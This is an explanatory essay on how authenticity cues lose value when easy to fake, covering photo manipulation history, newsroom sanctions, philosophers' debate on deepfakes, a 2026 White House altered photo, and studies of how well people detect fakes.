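# How public trust adjusted to doctored photos, spam, ghostwriting and stock images, and what that suggests for AI media and AI agents

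## What changes when a sign of authenticity becomes cheap to fake

People seldom investigate whether a photograph, a letter or an email is genuine. They rely on authenticity cues, such as the look of a camera image, the name above an article or the address a message came from. A cue works as long as genuine items carry it and most fakes do not, which usually depends on it taking skill, money or time to copy. An authenticity shock is a change that makes a trusted cue easy to fake, or so common that people learn nothing from it.

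Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, has made signs of authenticity easier to fake. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a "cost collapse" in which jobs that once required a video editor or a voice actor now take a prompt or a ready-made service, and a deceiver can keep trying until the result looks right. AI agents, which send messages, buy things or make bookings for someone else, extend the problem from media to actions, since a message or a booking used to be fair evidence that a person had made it. Doctored photos, spam, ghostwriting and stock images affected earlier signs of authenticity in a similar way, and the public has had years to adjust to them.

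Photo manipulation made a realistic look weaker evidence that a photo was genuine. A convincing composite once took special equipment and a lot of labour. By the mid-1990s almost anyone could make a nearly seamless one at home, as Tom Wheeler and Tim Gleason of the University of Oregon warned in an article excerpted in Vallaeys (1998), *A Stanford university CS 201 Project*. Once spammers could send bulk email for next to nothing, receiving a message no longer meant that somebody had a reason to write to you. Ghostwriting, in which one person writes and another signs, made a byline a less reliable sign of who chose the words. Stock photography differs because nobody forges anything. Picture libraries license the same image to any number of buyers, so the smiling colleagues on a company's website may not work there.

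### Why a cue loses its value

People trusted video for longer than photographs. *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (Axios, 2019) reported that they trusted it partly because faking it was expensive and slow. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine learning, reduce the amount of information that videos carry. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains this with Fallis's comparison to snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have much the same colouring. How much a predator can learn from the colouring depends on how often venomous snakes have it compared with harmless ones. If there are more king snakes, the colouring becomes a weaker sign of venom, even though coral snakes look the same.

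Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on the loss. Say that a share p of the items in some channel is fake, and that the cue appears on a fraction a of the genuine items and a fraction b of the fakes. Then

P(genuine | cue) = (1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + pb)

The numerator is the share of all items that are genuine and carry the cue, and the denominator is the share of all items that carry the cue, genuine or not. Suppose 95% of genuine items have the cue, so a = 0.95, and a technical change raises b from 0.05 to 0.95.

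| Share of items that are fake (p) | Chance that an item with the cue is genuine, b = 0.05 | The same chance, b = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 95% |
| 20% | 98.7% | 80% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, a equals b, so the probability that an item with the cue is genuine is 1 − p, which is what a person would guess without looking at the item. The cue used to multiply the odds of genuineness by 19 (0.95 / 0.05) and now multiplies them by 1. This lowers the probability by only about five percentage points where fakes are rare, but by 45 where they make up half the channel.

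Convincing fakes may well become common, because more people will find it worthwhile to copy a cue when copying it is easy. Harris argues that the threat to knowledge comes from how likely convincing fakes are to turn up, which depends on who can make them, who wants to, and who is able and willing to remove them. That likelihood varies from one video to another. A clip of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than a clip of the same politician saying a platitude, since nobody has much reason to forge the platitude.

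Not everyone accepts that the loss is serious. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) replies to Fallis that deepfakes may raise the probability of false positives and still pose a negligible threat, which is the situation in the table's top row. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) points out that b was never close to zero, because people have long edited footage misleadingly, slowed it down or shown it out of context. It also draws on the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who holds that photographs kept their credibility in newsrooms after digital editing arrived because the profession punishes manipulation. This is a trust norm, a shared expectation about what people may rely on without checking and what counts as a breach. In the formula, sanctions can keep p low even after software has raised b.

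This reassurance applies only to averages. The philosopher Regina Rini, whose argument Habgood-Coote disputes, values recordings as a check on what people say, because a speaker who may be on tape has a reason to tell the truth. Few recordings provide this check, and they are the ones people have the strongest motive to forge, so a low p across all video is little reassurance to someone with a genuine tape of a bribe. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same rule to political recordings that lack a signed record of origin, and conclude that the harm falls on the genuine ones. They measure the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty person gains by calling genuine evidence fake, as one minus the probability that the recording is genuine. On the figures above, with the cue broken, that dividend ranges from 5% to 50%.

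Nobody scrolling through a feed knows p, so people guess it. Harris leaves open the possibility that merely believing fakes are easy to make is enough to undermine what a person can learn from a genuine item. If so, publicity about fakes could reduce trust in real photographs well before many fakes exist.

### When checking pays

Someone who no longer trusts a cue can look further, but looking takes time. It is worth it when

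cost of checking < chance it is fake × loss if fooled × chance the check catches it

The chance of a fake in this rule is the chance that remains after seeing the cue, which is one minus the result of the Bayes calculation. The numbers in the following two examples are only illustrative. Suppose a video in a feed has a 30% chance of being fake, believing it would cost the viewer ten cents' worth of embarrassment or wasted time, and a quick search exposes 70% of fakes. Checking is worth 0.3 × $0.10 × 0.7, or about two cents. Now suppose an email asks for a $5,000 bank transfer, only 2% of such emails are fraudulent, and a phone call to the payee catches 90% of the frauds. Checking is worth 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.9, or $90. The video is hardly worth checking, even though it is fifteen times as likely to be fake.

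In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), the computer scientist Cormac Herley used this kind of calculation to argue that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because following the advice takes everyone effort every day while the harm falls on a few. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, advice against it saves time overall only if following it takes each user less than 0.98 seconds a day. Herley also estimated that if users spent a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing (fake sites and messages that harvest passwords), their time would be worth about a hundred times all phishing losses. He valued an hour at $14.50, twice the American minimum wage. At that rate, the two-cent video is worth about five seconds of checking, and the bank transfer more than six hours.

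Herley's conclusion depends on American banks having repaid customers for nearly all the money stolen from their accounts. A customer who sends the money himself because of a forged message may not be repaid, in which case the loss in the formula is his own. The rule also counts only losses to the person who does the checking. A viewer who believes a forged clip loses almost nothing, but the person in the clip may lose a job. When many viewers each sensibly skip checking, the combined harm to someone else can be large.

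### Five ways to respond

Once a cue has failed, people can do any of five things, and most will mix them.

The response that takes the least effort is to ignore the cue and carry on. People show authenticity indifference when they know a picture may not be genuine but share it, or buy something because of it, just as they did before. Evidence of this indifference has to show both that they knew and that their behaviour stayed the same. Counts of clicks and shares aren't enough on their own, because people who never suspected a fake would have shared the picture too.

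Others stop using the channel. Harris cites the philosopher Sven Bernecker, who recommends "news abstinence", reading less news and avoiding some sources and topics altogether. People who avoid false beliefs this way also miss true ones. Falling use would support the idea that fakes drive people away if those who see the most fakes leave fastest. A general decline might only mean that a better channel has appeared.

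A verification habit is a check that ordinary people regularly make themselves before relying on something, such as calling a supplier on a known number before paying into a new account. Records of searches and calls are better evidence of such a habit than people's own reports that they check. The checks also have to work, because a habit that misses most fakes takes time and, by the rule above, brings almost no benefit.

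Delegated verification leaves checking to an institution or a machine. Herley's figures for a single spam campaign show why this can be worthwhile when personal checking is not. The spammers sent 350 million messages and made $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached inboxes and each took two seconds of attention, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth $28,188. No recipient had reason to do much about two seconds, but a mail provider that serves all of them could justify a good deal of work. Newsrooms offer a similar benefit because, as Harris argues, a video's appearance in a trusted outlet is evidence for it beyond what the video shows.

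Bayes' rule also applies to a checker that people delegate to. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works through a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items, in a channel where 1% of items are fake. Out of 10,000 items, it flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 99 genuine ones, so only about 48% of its flags are right. The paper argues that a score like that may justify a closer look but is far too weak for a public accusation. If delegation worked, fewer fakes would reach people who make no extra effort, and people would complain or leave when the checker failed.

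Finally, people can accept the practice as a convention, and then it is no longer a deception. Acceptance is easy to confuse with indifference, and telling them apart requires testing what the audience expects.

### Expecting a practice and approving of it

Wheeler and Gleason, working out when a publication may alter a photograph, argued that readers have a "qualified expectation of reality". In their account, readers expect what a photograph shows to correspond to the world in some strong sense, but they already allow for cropping, fish-eye lenses and the touching-up of fashion models. An editor deceives them by going beyond what they allow for. Wilson, in *Digital Ethics in an age of instantaneous publication*, reduces the original tests to four questions: whether the picture shows more than the photographer saw through the viewfinder, whether the processing went beyond darkroom routine,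 whether readers would miss the alteration, and whether the image is not obviously false.

Gallicano, Cho and Bivins, in *What Do Blog Readers Think?*, extend the theory to any communication, including ghostwritten blog posts. Their version also has four tests, and passing one is enough. Readers may recognise the fiction at once, as they did when the magazine Spy put a pregnant Bruce Willis on its cover. The context may show that it is fiction, as a supermarket tabloid's does. The publisher may disclose it clearly enough that no reasonable person would be misled. Or the change may be too small to affect the essence of the communication, as when a press officer corrects the commas in a chief executive's draft.

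The more of a picture's meaning is invented, the more disclosure it needs. When Rolling Stone removed the actor Don Johnson's pistol and holster from a 1985 cover, Wheeler and Gleason thought a few words in the credit line would have been enough. They criticized New York Newsday more strongly for a front page that showed the skaters Tonya Harding and Nancy Kerrigan together on the ice at a meeting that had not yet happened. The caption said the picture was a composite, but the invented meeting was the whole point of the picture and the main reason to buy the paper.

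Wilson's survey of photojournalists, students and teachers offers some support for the idea that it matters whether viewers can see an alteration. Respondents judged two altered pictures from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The Atlantic had visibly blurred a victim's face, which 36% of professionals and 49% of the college group accepted. The New York Daily News had invisibly edited out a woman's broken bones, which only 18% and 19% accepted. The motives and the injuries also differed, so visibility cannot explain the whole gap.

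A practice that passes the tests doesn't fool its audience, but the audience may still disapprove of it. Gallicano and colleagues therefore asked blog readers separately whether ghostwriting was common and whether it was okay, and more of them expected it than approved of it. Under the theory, a practice that everybody comes to expect passes the tests, however much people dislike it. Informed acceptance also requires terms, for instance that the named author supplies the ideas and approves the text. People who accept a practice on terms will object when someone breaks them, while an indifferent audience will not. Evidence for a convention would be an audience that knows about the practice, approves of it when asked, and still punishes a breach.

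### What people say and what they do

What people say in surveys about wanting authenticity (stated demand) can differ from what they give their attention, effort or money to (revealed demand), even when they answer honestly.

One reason is that people answer surveys on principle but act on particular cases. In Wilson's survey, 94% of college students agreed that alterations should stop at routine cropping, colour correction and the like, yet 71% of the 51 students approved of the blurred face. Saying you want authenticity in a questionnaire also takes no effort, while acting on it in daily life takes the minutes that Herley counted. A respondent may also answer as a citizen, thinking of the person in the forged clip, then scroll past as a viewer with ten cents at stake. Questions about conduct as well as feelings narrow the gap, such as the Pew Research Center's question to Americans about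 whether spam had made them use email less, but the answers still depend on what people remember and admit.

Behaviour can mislead in the other direction, because people who do not check may still care about fakes. They may have no check worth the trouble, or someone else may already be checking for them. A person with a good spam filter spends almost no effort on spam, so a researcher who measured only effort would wrongly conclude that the person did not mind it.

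## How newsrooms made photo manipulation an offence

In the spring of 1869 a New York court heard charges of fraud and larceny against William Mumler, a photographer who used multiple exposures to place pale figures of the dead behind his living sitters. *I believe in faking*, by the journalism historian Andie Tucher (2017), reports that several expert witnesses called the pictures shams, but many of his customers still believed in them. John J. Glover of Quincy, Massachusetts, insisted that the blurred old lady in his portrait was his mother. The court let Mumler go for lack of proof. On 4 May the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The column, which Habgood-Coote quotes as a forerunner of today's alarm about deepfakes, also raised concerns about private reputations and the historians of the future.

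By then, photographers had been altering pictures for more than twenty years. *Faking It* (Fineman, 2012), a history published by the Metropolitan Museum of Art, finds that nearly every trick people now associate with Photoshop was in use before the software existed. Early negatives could not capture land and sky together, so landscape photographers printed in a sky from a second negative, often using the same sky in many pictures. By the 1850s, retouched photographs hung in exhibitions, and photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep them out. In July 1863, Alexander Gardner and Timothy O'Sullivan moved corpses and weapons around the Gettysburg battlefield to improve their compositions, then labelled the same dead men as Union soldiers in one view and Confederates in another. After the Paris Commune fell in 1871, the portraitist Eugène Appert pasted Communards' heads onto actors'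 bodies and sold the results as photographs of real atrocities.

People had hardly any settled expectation that pictures like these would be accurate. Tucher argues that Americans of the period got their news from daily papers, which consisted almost entirely of words, and that readers were used to sorting the news reports from the jokes and tall tales printed beside them. They had no such habit with photographs. People kept pictures of current events on the mantelpiece or in an album, and had little reason to expect more truth from them than from a studio portrait with the wrinkles removed.

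### When faking was a skill

The word "fake" entered respectable journalism in the mid-1880s as a name for harmless embellishment. The Writer, a trade journal, described the practice in 1887 as "not exactly lying". Its example was a story about a professor's indiscretion in which the reporter had changed the woman's age and appearance. An 1894 handbook for young reporters let them imagine details as long as the essentials were true. Critics of faking always outnumbered its defenders, and by the late 1890s few reporters would defend it in public. Even Joseph Pulitzer's sensational New York World demanded accuracy on signs in its newsrooms.

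Commercial and art photographers took up the word "faking" just as reporters were dropping it. In 1902 one of them told the Photographers' Association of America that he believed in faking, meaning improving a picture by any means in one's power, and reportedly drew loud applause. One reason was that customers wanted it. A portraitist had written in 1897 that if a sixty-year-old wanted to look thirty, the photographer should get as close as he could. Edward Steichen argued in 1903 that faking was also unavoidable, because the photographer's choices shape the print and so make every photograph a fake from start to finish. Tucher suspects that professional pride played a part as well. Cheap hand cameras had put photography within anyone's reach, and skilled handwork on a print distinguished the professional from the hobbyist.

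### How "fake" became an accusation

Around 1900 smaller cameras, faster shutters and picture syndicates made it practical to cover events with photographs, and serious newspapers were staking their reputations on verifiable fact. Until then many editors had preferred drawings, because an artist could tidy up a crowd or untangle the legs of a galloping horse. At the New York Herald, artists no longer had to attend the events they drew. Photographers had to be there, and Tucher shows how they turned this limitation into their main selling point. Magazines ran stories about photographers who had carried their equipment up a cable of the Brooklyn Bridge, or nearly died under racehorses to get a head-on shot.

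They also advertised what they would not do, and the trade press helped by exposing the worst fakes. One newspaper had printed a picture of the wrong city on fire. Another had erased a crowd of onlookers from a photograph of the King of England inspecting a machine gun. A third had paid a young woman ten dollars to stage a suicide by hanging by the neck for a few seconds. The trade press said almost nothing about the small improvements to snow or sky that nearly everyone made. News photographers have kept roughly that division ever since, condemning invented scenes but tolerating routine darkroom changes.

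Tucher's evidence comes from trade journals and popular magazines in which photographers were promoting themselves, so it shows what the profession promised better than what newspapers printed. In the 1920s and 1930s the New York Evening Graphic was still illustrating scandals with "composographs", collages of actors, staged backgrounds and stock photos of the people involved. The papers that followed the norm were those that wanted a reputation for seriousness.

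In *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (Cardiff University, 2023), a short version of his argument, Habgood-Coote suggests that American illustrated newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s are perhaps the best historical model for what pessimists fear from deepfakes, and notes that the outcome was a set of professional norms. Tucher's account makes the parallel less reassuring. Photographs were almost absent from the mass daily press in those decades, and many readers preferred drawings, so fakes had little trust in news photographs to destroy. The profession built trust in a new medium by policing itself. That was easier than what digital editing required, which was keeping the trust of a public that already relied on photographs and then learned how easy they were to fake.

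### Digital editing and the price of a breach

In 1985 the Whole Earth Review put a doctored photograph of a UFO on its cover and announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything". The first well-known case of digital photo manipulation had happened three years earlier.

| Case | What changed | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Geographic cover, 1982 | Staff moved two of the Giza pyramids closer together to fit a horizontal picture onto an upright cover | The cover did not match the original frame | The editor defended the change; the magazine later called it a mistake |
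| Time cover, 1994 | An illustrator darkened O. J. Simpson's police mugshot | Newsweek ran the same mugshot unaltered that week | The managing editor explained himself to readers and denied any racial intent |
| Brian Walski, Los Angeles Times, 2003 | He merged two frames of a British soldier and Iraqi civilians | An employee of another paper, the Hartford Courant, saw the same civilians twice | The paper fired him |
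| Adnan Hajj, freelance for Reuters, 2006 | He copied and darkened smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air strike | Bloggers spotted the repeating pattern | Reuters dropped him and withdrew all 920 of his pictures |
| Narciso Contreras, freelance for the Associated Press (AP), 2014 | He removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture of a Syrian fighter | He told his editors | AP cut ties and took his roughly 500 pictures out of its archive |
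| Princess of Wales family photograph, 2024 | She edited a Mother's Day picture that Kensington Palace then issued | People noticed that her daughter's sleeve did not line up | The big agencies told clients to stop using it, and she apologised the next day |

Penalties grew from embarrassment to expulsion, even for edits that misled nobody about anything important. The camera Contreras edited out had no bearing on the war, and AP reviewed his work and found no other altered pictures. Under Wheeler and Gleason's test, a change deceives only if it alters the essence of the picture, so AP's rule is stricter than what readers expect. It is also easier to enforce, because an editor only has to check whether something in the frame was changed, not whether the change mattered.

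These are also only the cases we know about. All but Contreras's came to light because the editing left a visible flaw or an original turned up for comparison, and rivals, bloggers and viewers found most of them before the publisher did. Nobody knows how many careful edits went unnoticed, and software that leaves no duplicated civilians or repeating smoke makes it harder to find out.

Disputes continue over how much a photographer may darken or lighten a picture. Contest officials took back three awards from Patrick Schneider of The Charlotte Observer because he had digitally darkened parts of his photographs, although darkroom printers had long been allowed to do much the same. World Press Photo, the best-known international contest, disqualified 20% of its finalists in 2015, mostly for excessive processing. It then published a code of ethics that explained what counts as manipulation, but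 the next year's rate was still 16%. This suggests that many professionals either did not understand the rules or thought breaking them was worth the risk.

Editors outside hard news tolerate more photo manipulation. In the year that the Los Angeles Times fired Walski, Sports Illustrated erased a player from a World Cup photograph of the footballer Mia Hamm. That September, a survey reported in *Is Seeing Believing?* (Fahmy, Fosdick and Johnson, 2005) asked 210 members of the American Society of Magazine Editors how willing they were to alter photographs. On a scale from 0 to 10, their willingness to correct colour averaged 7.15, to remove distractions 5.5, to change skin tone 3.74 and to combine images 2.79. Editors at news and finance magazines averaged 3.64 on an index of all such changes, against 5.53 at fashion, home and lifestyle titles. Only 7% of the respondents worked in news or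 finance, so the overall averages mostly describe other kinds of magazine.

The same editors were lukewarm about telling readers that a picture had been altered. Labelling it "photo illustration" scored 6.46 out of 10, while giving no notice and relying on the magazine's reputation scored 6.27. The researchers had proposed "photation marks" to show that a picture was unaltered, much as quotation marks show that words are exact, but these scored 4.69. Editors preferred to label altered pictures and let readers assume the rest were genuine, which works only if readers trust the publication.

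AP applied the same rule to generative AI in standards it issued in August 2023. Staff may not use it to add or remove any element of a photograph, video or audio recording. They also may not send out AI images that they suspect of depicting reality falsely, unless the image is the subject of the story and the caption makes its origin clear. That year, World Press Photo announced that it would admit AI-generated images in one contest category, then reversed the decision after photographers protested.

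### Whether trust rests on the camera or the profession

Philosophers disagree about whether photographs stay believable because of these sanctions. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, holds that recordings can both deter people from lying and correct a false account afterwards, as the White House tapes did when Richard Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up. She thinks deterrence matters more.

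She thinks recordings can do either job only because watching one is close to seeing the event. Once any recording might be fake, the viewer has to trust whoever made it, so it counts only as that person's word and can no longer settle a dispute between other people's accounts. Her main fear is therefore that people will stop believing any recordings, even true ones.

Photoshop had been around for decades without causing any such collapse. Rini's explanation is that still photographs did lose some of their authority, but people could check them against video. When a picture spread in 2019 that seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger on stage, a journalist went looking for the video. Convincing fake video would take away that check. She adds that video grips people more than stills do, and that machine learning can quickly produce new fakes to order and in bulk whenever somebody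 challenges the first one.

Fallis worries that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry, while Rini worries that they change the kind of evidence a video is. Habgood-Coote considers Fallis's worry milder because the loss is only quantitative, but a quantitative loss can still be large. Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* describes the threat as serious, and he told Axios that if deepfakes become cheap and easy, videos and photographs would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

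Habgood-Coote argues that viewers have always relied on more than the camera. He draws on the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's point that someone reading a thermometer depends on the people who designed and maintain it, and may fairly blame them if it is wrong. In the same way, someone looking at a news photograph depends on photographers and editors keeping to their rules. As evidence, he cites Lopes's point that news photographs remained credible after digital editing arrived because the profession punishes manipulation. On this view, deepfakes are further violations of rules that some people have always broken. Habgood-Coote also doubts that only something other than testimony can check testimony, since separate accounts can be checked against one another.

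If trust in news photographs came from the camera's mechanical link to the scene, they should have lost credibility when software broke that link, whatever editors did. If trust comes from sanctions, photographs should stay credible only where their makers risk a penalty.

### A false picture with no editor in the way

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota, where an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official serves as a pastor. Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, posted a photograph of her in custody, looking composed. About half an hour later, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), the White House posted the same picture on X with her face changed so that she seemed to be sobbing. According to *Beware* (2026), on Deeplinks, the blog of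 the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the alteration also darkened her skin, as Time had done to Simpson's. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reported that the picture was highly realistic and carried no watermark or other notice of the change.

The correction came within a day or so. People could compare the image with Noem's version, and a lawyer who had watched the arrest said Levy Armstrong had been calm. She then released a seven-minute video her husband had shot. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that she does not appear to cry at any point in it. An agent filming her told her, "We don't want to create a false narrative." Software was less helpful. Google's detector, which looks for hidden marks left by the company's own AI tools, first flagged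 the image as altered but labelled it authentic in a later test.

So far the case supports Rini's view, since a video corrected a photograph. It also supports Habgood-Coote's view, because a husband's video is not neutral evidence and much of this one's credibility came from matching the secretary's own picture.

The White House faced no comparable penalty. Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, answered the criticism with "The memes will continue." Ron Kuby, a veteran civil rights lawyer, told The Intercept that he expected no meaningful sanction from a judge. The Los Angeles Times could fire Walski because it employed him, and the agencies could withdraw the royal photograph because the palace was using them to reach newspapers. The White House posted directly to X, so no picture desk could refuse or recall the image.

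A simple rule, with the same shape as the one for when checking pays, describes the difference. Faking is worthwhile when

benefit of the fake > chance of exposure × penalty

A news photographer can lose his career over a fake, so even a modest chance of exposure should deter him. When the penalty is close to zero, a fake can still be worthwhile even if exposure is certain. In this case exposure may even have helped. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, quotes Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, who says that people who live online will recognise a meme at once, while grandparents may think the picture looks real and ask their children about it. He thinks a fierce reaction helps it go viral. Better detection tools would have done little to deter someone who reasons this way.

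Henry describes two audiences with different expectations of the same picture. Under the qualified expectation of reality, the picture might be acceptable for the first audience, but it deceives the second, who were not told it was altered. David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell University, thinks calling it a meme was presumably a way to avoid criticism for posting manipulated media.

None of this contradicts Lopes and Habgood-Coote, who would expect unreliable pictures in a channel without penalties. But their argument is reassuring only about photographs that pass through an institution with the power to punish, and a social media post need not pass through one. Journalists still checked the White House picture, but only after it was published, and Rini points out that corrections rarely reach as many people as the fakes they correct.

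### What the public came to believe

Researchers know much more about the profession's rules than about how those rules affected the public. Fahmy and colleagues noted in 2005 that most research on digital alteration had looked at public perceptions, and they summarised two studies of readers. Greer and Gosen found in 2002 that readers tolerate minor edits such as lightening and darkening, but that photographs lose credibility as alteration increases. Huang found in 2001 that readers expect publications to tell them about digital alterations. Wilson's survey of a small group of students points the same way. These studies describe what people think of an altered picture once a researcher has raised the subject. As summarised, they do not follow the public over the years in which newsrooms were firing people, so they cannot show whether the firings increased trust in news photographs.

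General surveys of trust can't isolate the effect of photo manipulation. A National Opinion Research Center poll found that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the press fell from 18% to 11% between 1986 and 1996, as digital editing was spreading through newsrooms. But the poll measured confidence in the press as a whole, and people had many other reasons to lose it.

The gap matters to the philosophers' dispute because each side relies on a claim about the public. Lopes writes that people continue to trust photography, while Rini writes that Photoshop has already eroded the authority of still photographs. A survey that asked the same people about news photographs, advertisements and pictures from strangers, before and after a scandal such as Hajj's, could have shown whose claim was more accurate. Experiments on whether viewers can spot an altered image don't settle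 the question, since people may trust a newspaper's pictures without being able to check them.

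## How well viewers spot fakes, whether they check, and when they doubt real images

Anyone who doubts a photograph can examine it more closely or look for information about it elsewhere. If the public had responded to Photoshop by making a habit of checking photos, people would by now be good at spotting fakes, or would often look photos up, or both. Researchers have tested how well people spot fakes much more thoroughly than how often they look photos up, because a spotting test requires only a web page of pictures and a count of right answers.

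### Judging by eye

*Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) tested whether people could spot changes made with ordinary editing software to photographs of people in everyday settings. The changes included whitening teeth, adding a boat to a river, bending the top of a bridge to an impossible angle and flipping a face so that the light fell on the wrong side. In the first experiment, 707 volunteers each judged ten photographs, half of them altered, with no time limit. They were right 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even people who correctly called a picture altered often could not say where. Volunteers picked the right area for 45% of the alterations, compared with 24% expected by chance.

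Nightingale took the photographs for her second experiment herself, so nobody could have edited them beforehand. This time all 659 volunteers had to point to where an alteration was most likely, even if they thought there wasn't one. They caught 65% of the altered pictures, up from 60%, but accepted 58% of the originals as real, down from 72%.

A person can catch more fakes just by growing more suspicious, and somebody who calls every picture fake catches them all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements like these, separates suspicion from skill. If H is the share of fakes that viewers catch, and F is the share of genuine items that they wrongly call fake, then

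sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero, however suspicious the guesser is. A positive c means that viewers lean towards calling things genuine. Between the two experiments, c moved from 0.16 to −0.07 while d′ fell from 0.80 to 0.56. The volunteers who had to hunt for an alteration doubted more pictures, but were no better at telling which ones deserved it. The photographs had changed too, so the new instructions may not explain the whole difference.

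Studies using AI-generated material have mostly found similar scores. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a week of play in August 2024 on a Microsoft online quiz, in which 12,500 people judged 15 pictures per game. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used photographs of the kind people attach to refund claims and small lawsuits, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. It paired 200 real ones with lookalikes from six image generators, and 136 people without forensic training judged 20 each. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 87 people 36 silent video clips, half of them made with AI. The exception is *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), in which 1,664 people judged faces from two image models available in July 2025 and did much better.

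| Test | What people judged | Correct overall | Fakes caught | Genuine items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, first experiment | Hand-edited photographs | 66% | 60% | 72% |
| Nightingale and colleagues, second experiment | Hand-edited photographs | 62% | 65% | 58% |
| Roca and colleagues | AI images of many kinds | 62% | 63% | about 60% |
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | AI portraits | 85% | 85% | 86% |
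| Tan and colleagues | AI pictures of damaged goods, receipts and the like | 65% | 65% | 64% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | AI video | 60% | 57% | 64% |

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants got 62.5% right.

These steady scores do not prove that viewers have kept pace with the software, because a score depends heavily on which pictures the researchers chose. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately picked hard Midjourney pictures, many of them simple portraits, and his 165 users scored 54%. The 65% in the test by Tan and colleagues is an average over very different generators. People caught 93% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3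 Pro Image, which is no better than guessing. A forger can choose the generator, so the 48.5% is more relevant to deliberate fraud.

Viewers seem to have learned to spot fakes partly by their style. Roca and colleagues suggest that people now recognise the polished, studio-like look of the popular generators, and so are fooled more often by fakes that look amateurish. The same knowledge can make them doubt real photographs. Of more than a thousand pictures in the Microsoft quiz, only three fooled over 80% of the people who saw them, and all three were genuine. Only 12.6% of players accepted the hardest, which showed American troops in Afghanistan beside a helicopter whose rotor blades seem frozen in the air. Tan's participants rejected 51% of the real receipts. Sarfraz and colleagues found that viewers took real footage of natural scenery for AI about half the time. Across all the clips,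 though, viewers called only about 47% AI when half of them were, which does not support the paper's conclusion that people generally lean towards assuming AI.

A viewer's judgement that a picture is fake is weak evidence that it is. By Bayes' rule, on Tan's figures, that judgement multiplies the odds of a fake by 1.8 (65.4 / 35.8). If 5% of the pictures in a channel were fake, a viewer with those error rates who judged 1,000 pictures would correctly reject 33 of the 50 fakes but also reject 340 genuine pictures, so only about 9% of the rejections would be right. For viewers as good as the portrait judges, about 24% would be right. These estimates assume that error rates stay the same when fakes are rarer than in the laboratory. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*.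 They varied the share of fakes in experiments with 2,215 people and found no significant effect on how well people told real speeches from fabricated ones.

Taking longer over a picture doesn't seem to help much either. The fastest fifth of answers in Tan's experiment took about 12 seconds, and 72% were correct. The slowest fifth took about two minutes, and 61% were correct, probably because people linger over the pictures they can't decide on. Participants also did no better on their last five pictures than on their first five. The two-cent video in the earlier example was worth about five seconds of checking, less than the fastest answers took.

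People have some sense of when they are guessing. In Tan's experiment, accuracy rose from about 30% when people rated their confidence at 2 on a seven-point scale to 82% when they rated it at 7. Xue's participants predicted on average that they would get 62% right, which was almost exactly what they got, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in individual judgements were also more inclined to call clips human-made and to say they would share them. Higher self-rated AI literacy and heavier use of AI tools both went with more overconfidence. The link with sharing is a correlation, and it concerns what people said they would do. Overconfidence was measured as confidence minus accuracy, so a low score alone can make someone appear overconfident.

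### What people go by instead

Cuihua Shen and colleagues tested what else people rely on to judge whether a picture is credible. In their experiment, described in UC Davis' *Fake or Real?*, 3,476 people each saw one picture in a mock-up of a web page or social media post and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. The researchers varied the named source, from the New York Times and the BBC to ordinary accounts with few followers, and the numbers of likes and shares. Neither made much difference to the ratings, but people's internet skills, photo-editing experience and social media use did predict them.

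This may not count against Habgood-Coote's view that people trust photographs because of the institutions behind them, since every picture in the experiment was fake. One showed a mouse's body with a cat's head, and someone who saw that under the name of the New York Times would have good reason to doubt that the newspaper published it. Without genuine pictures, the ratings also can't be used to calculate d′, so they reveal little about skill. The university presented the low scores as evidence that most people can identify fakes, but people who doubt every picture would also have given low scores.

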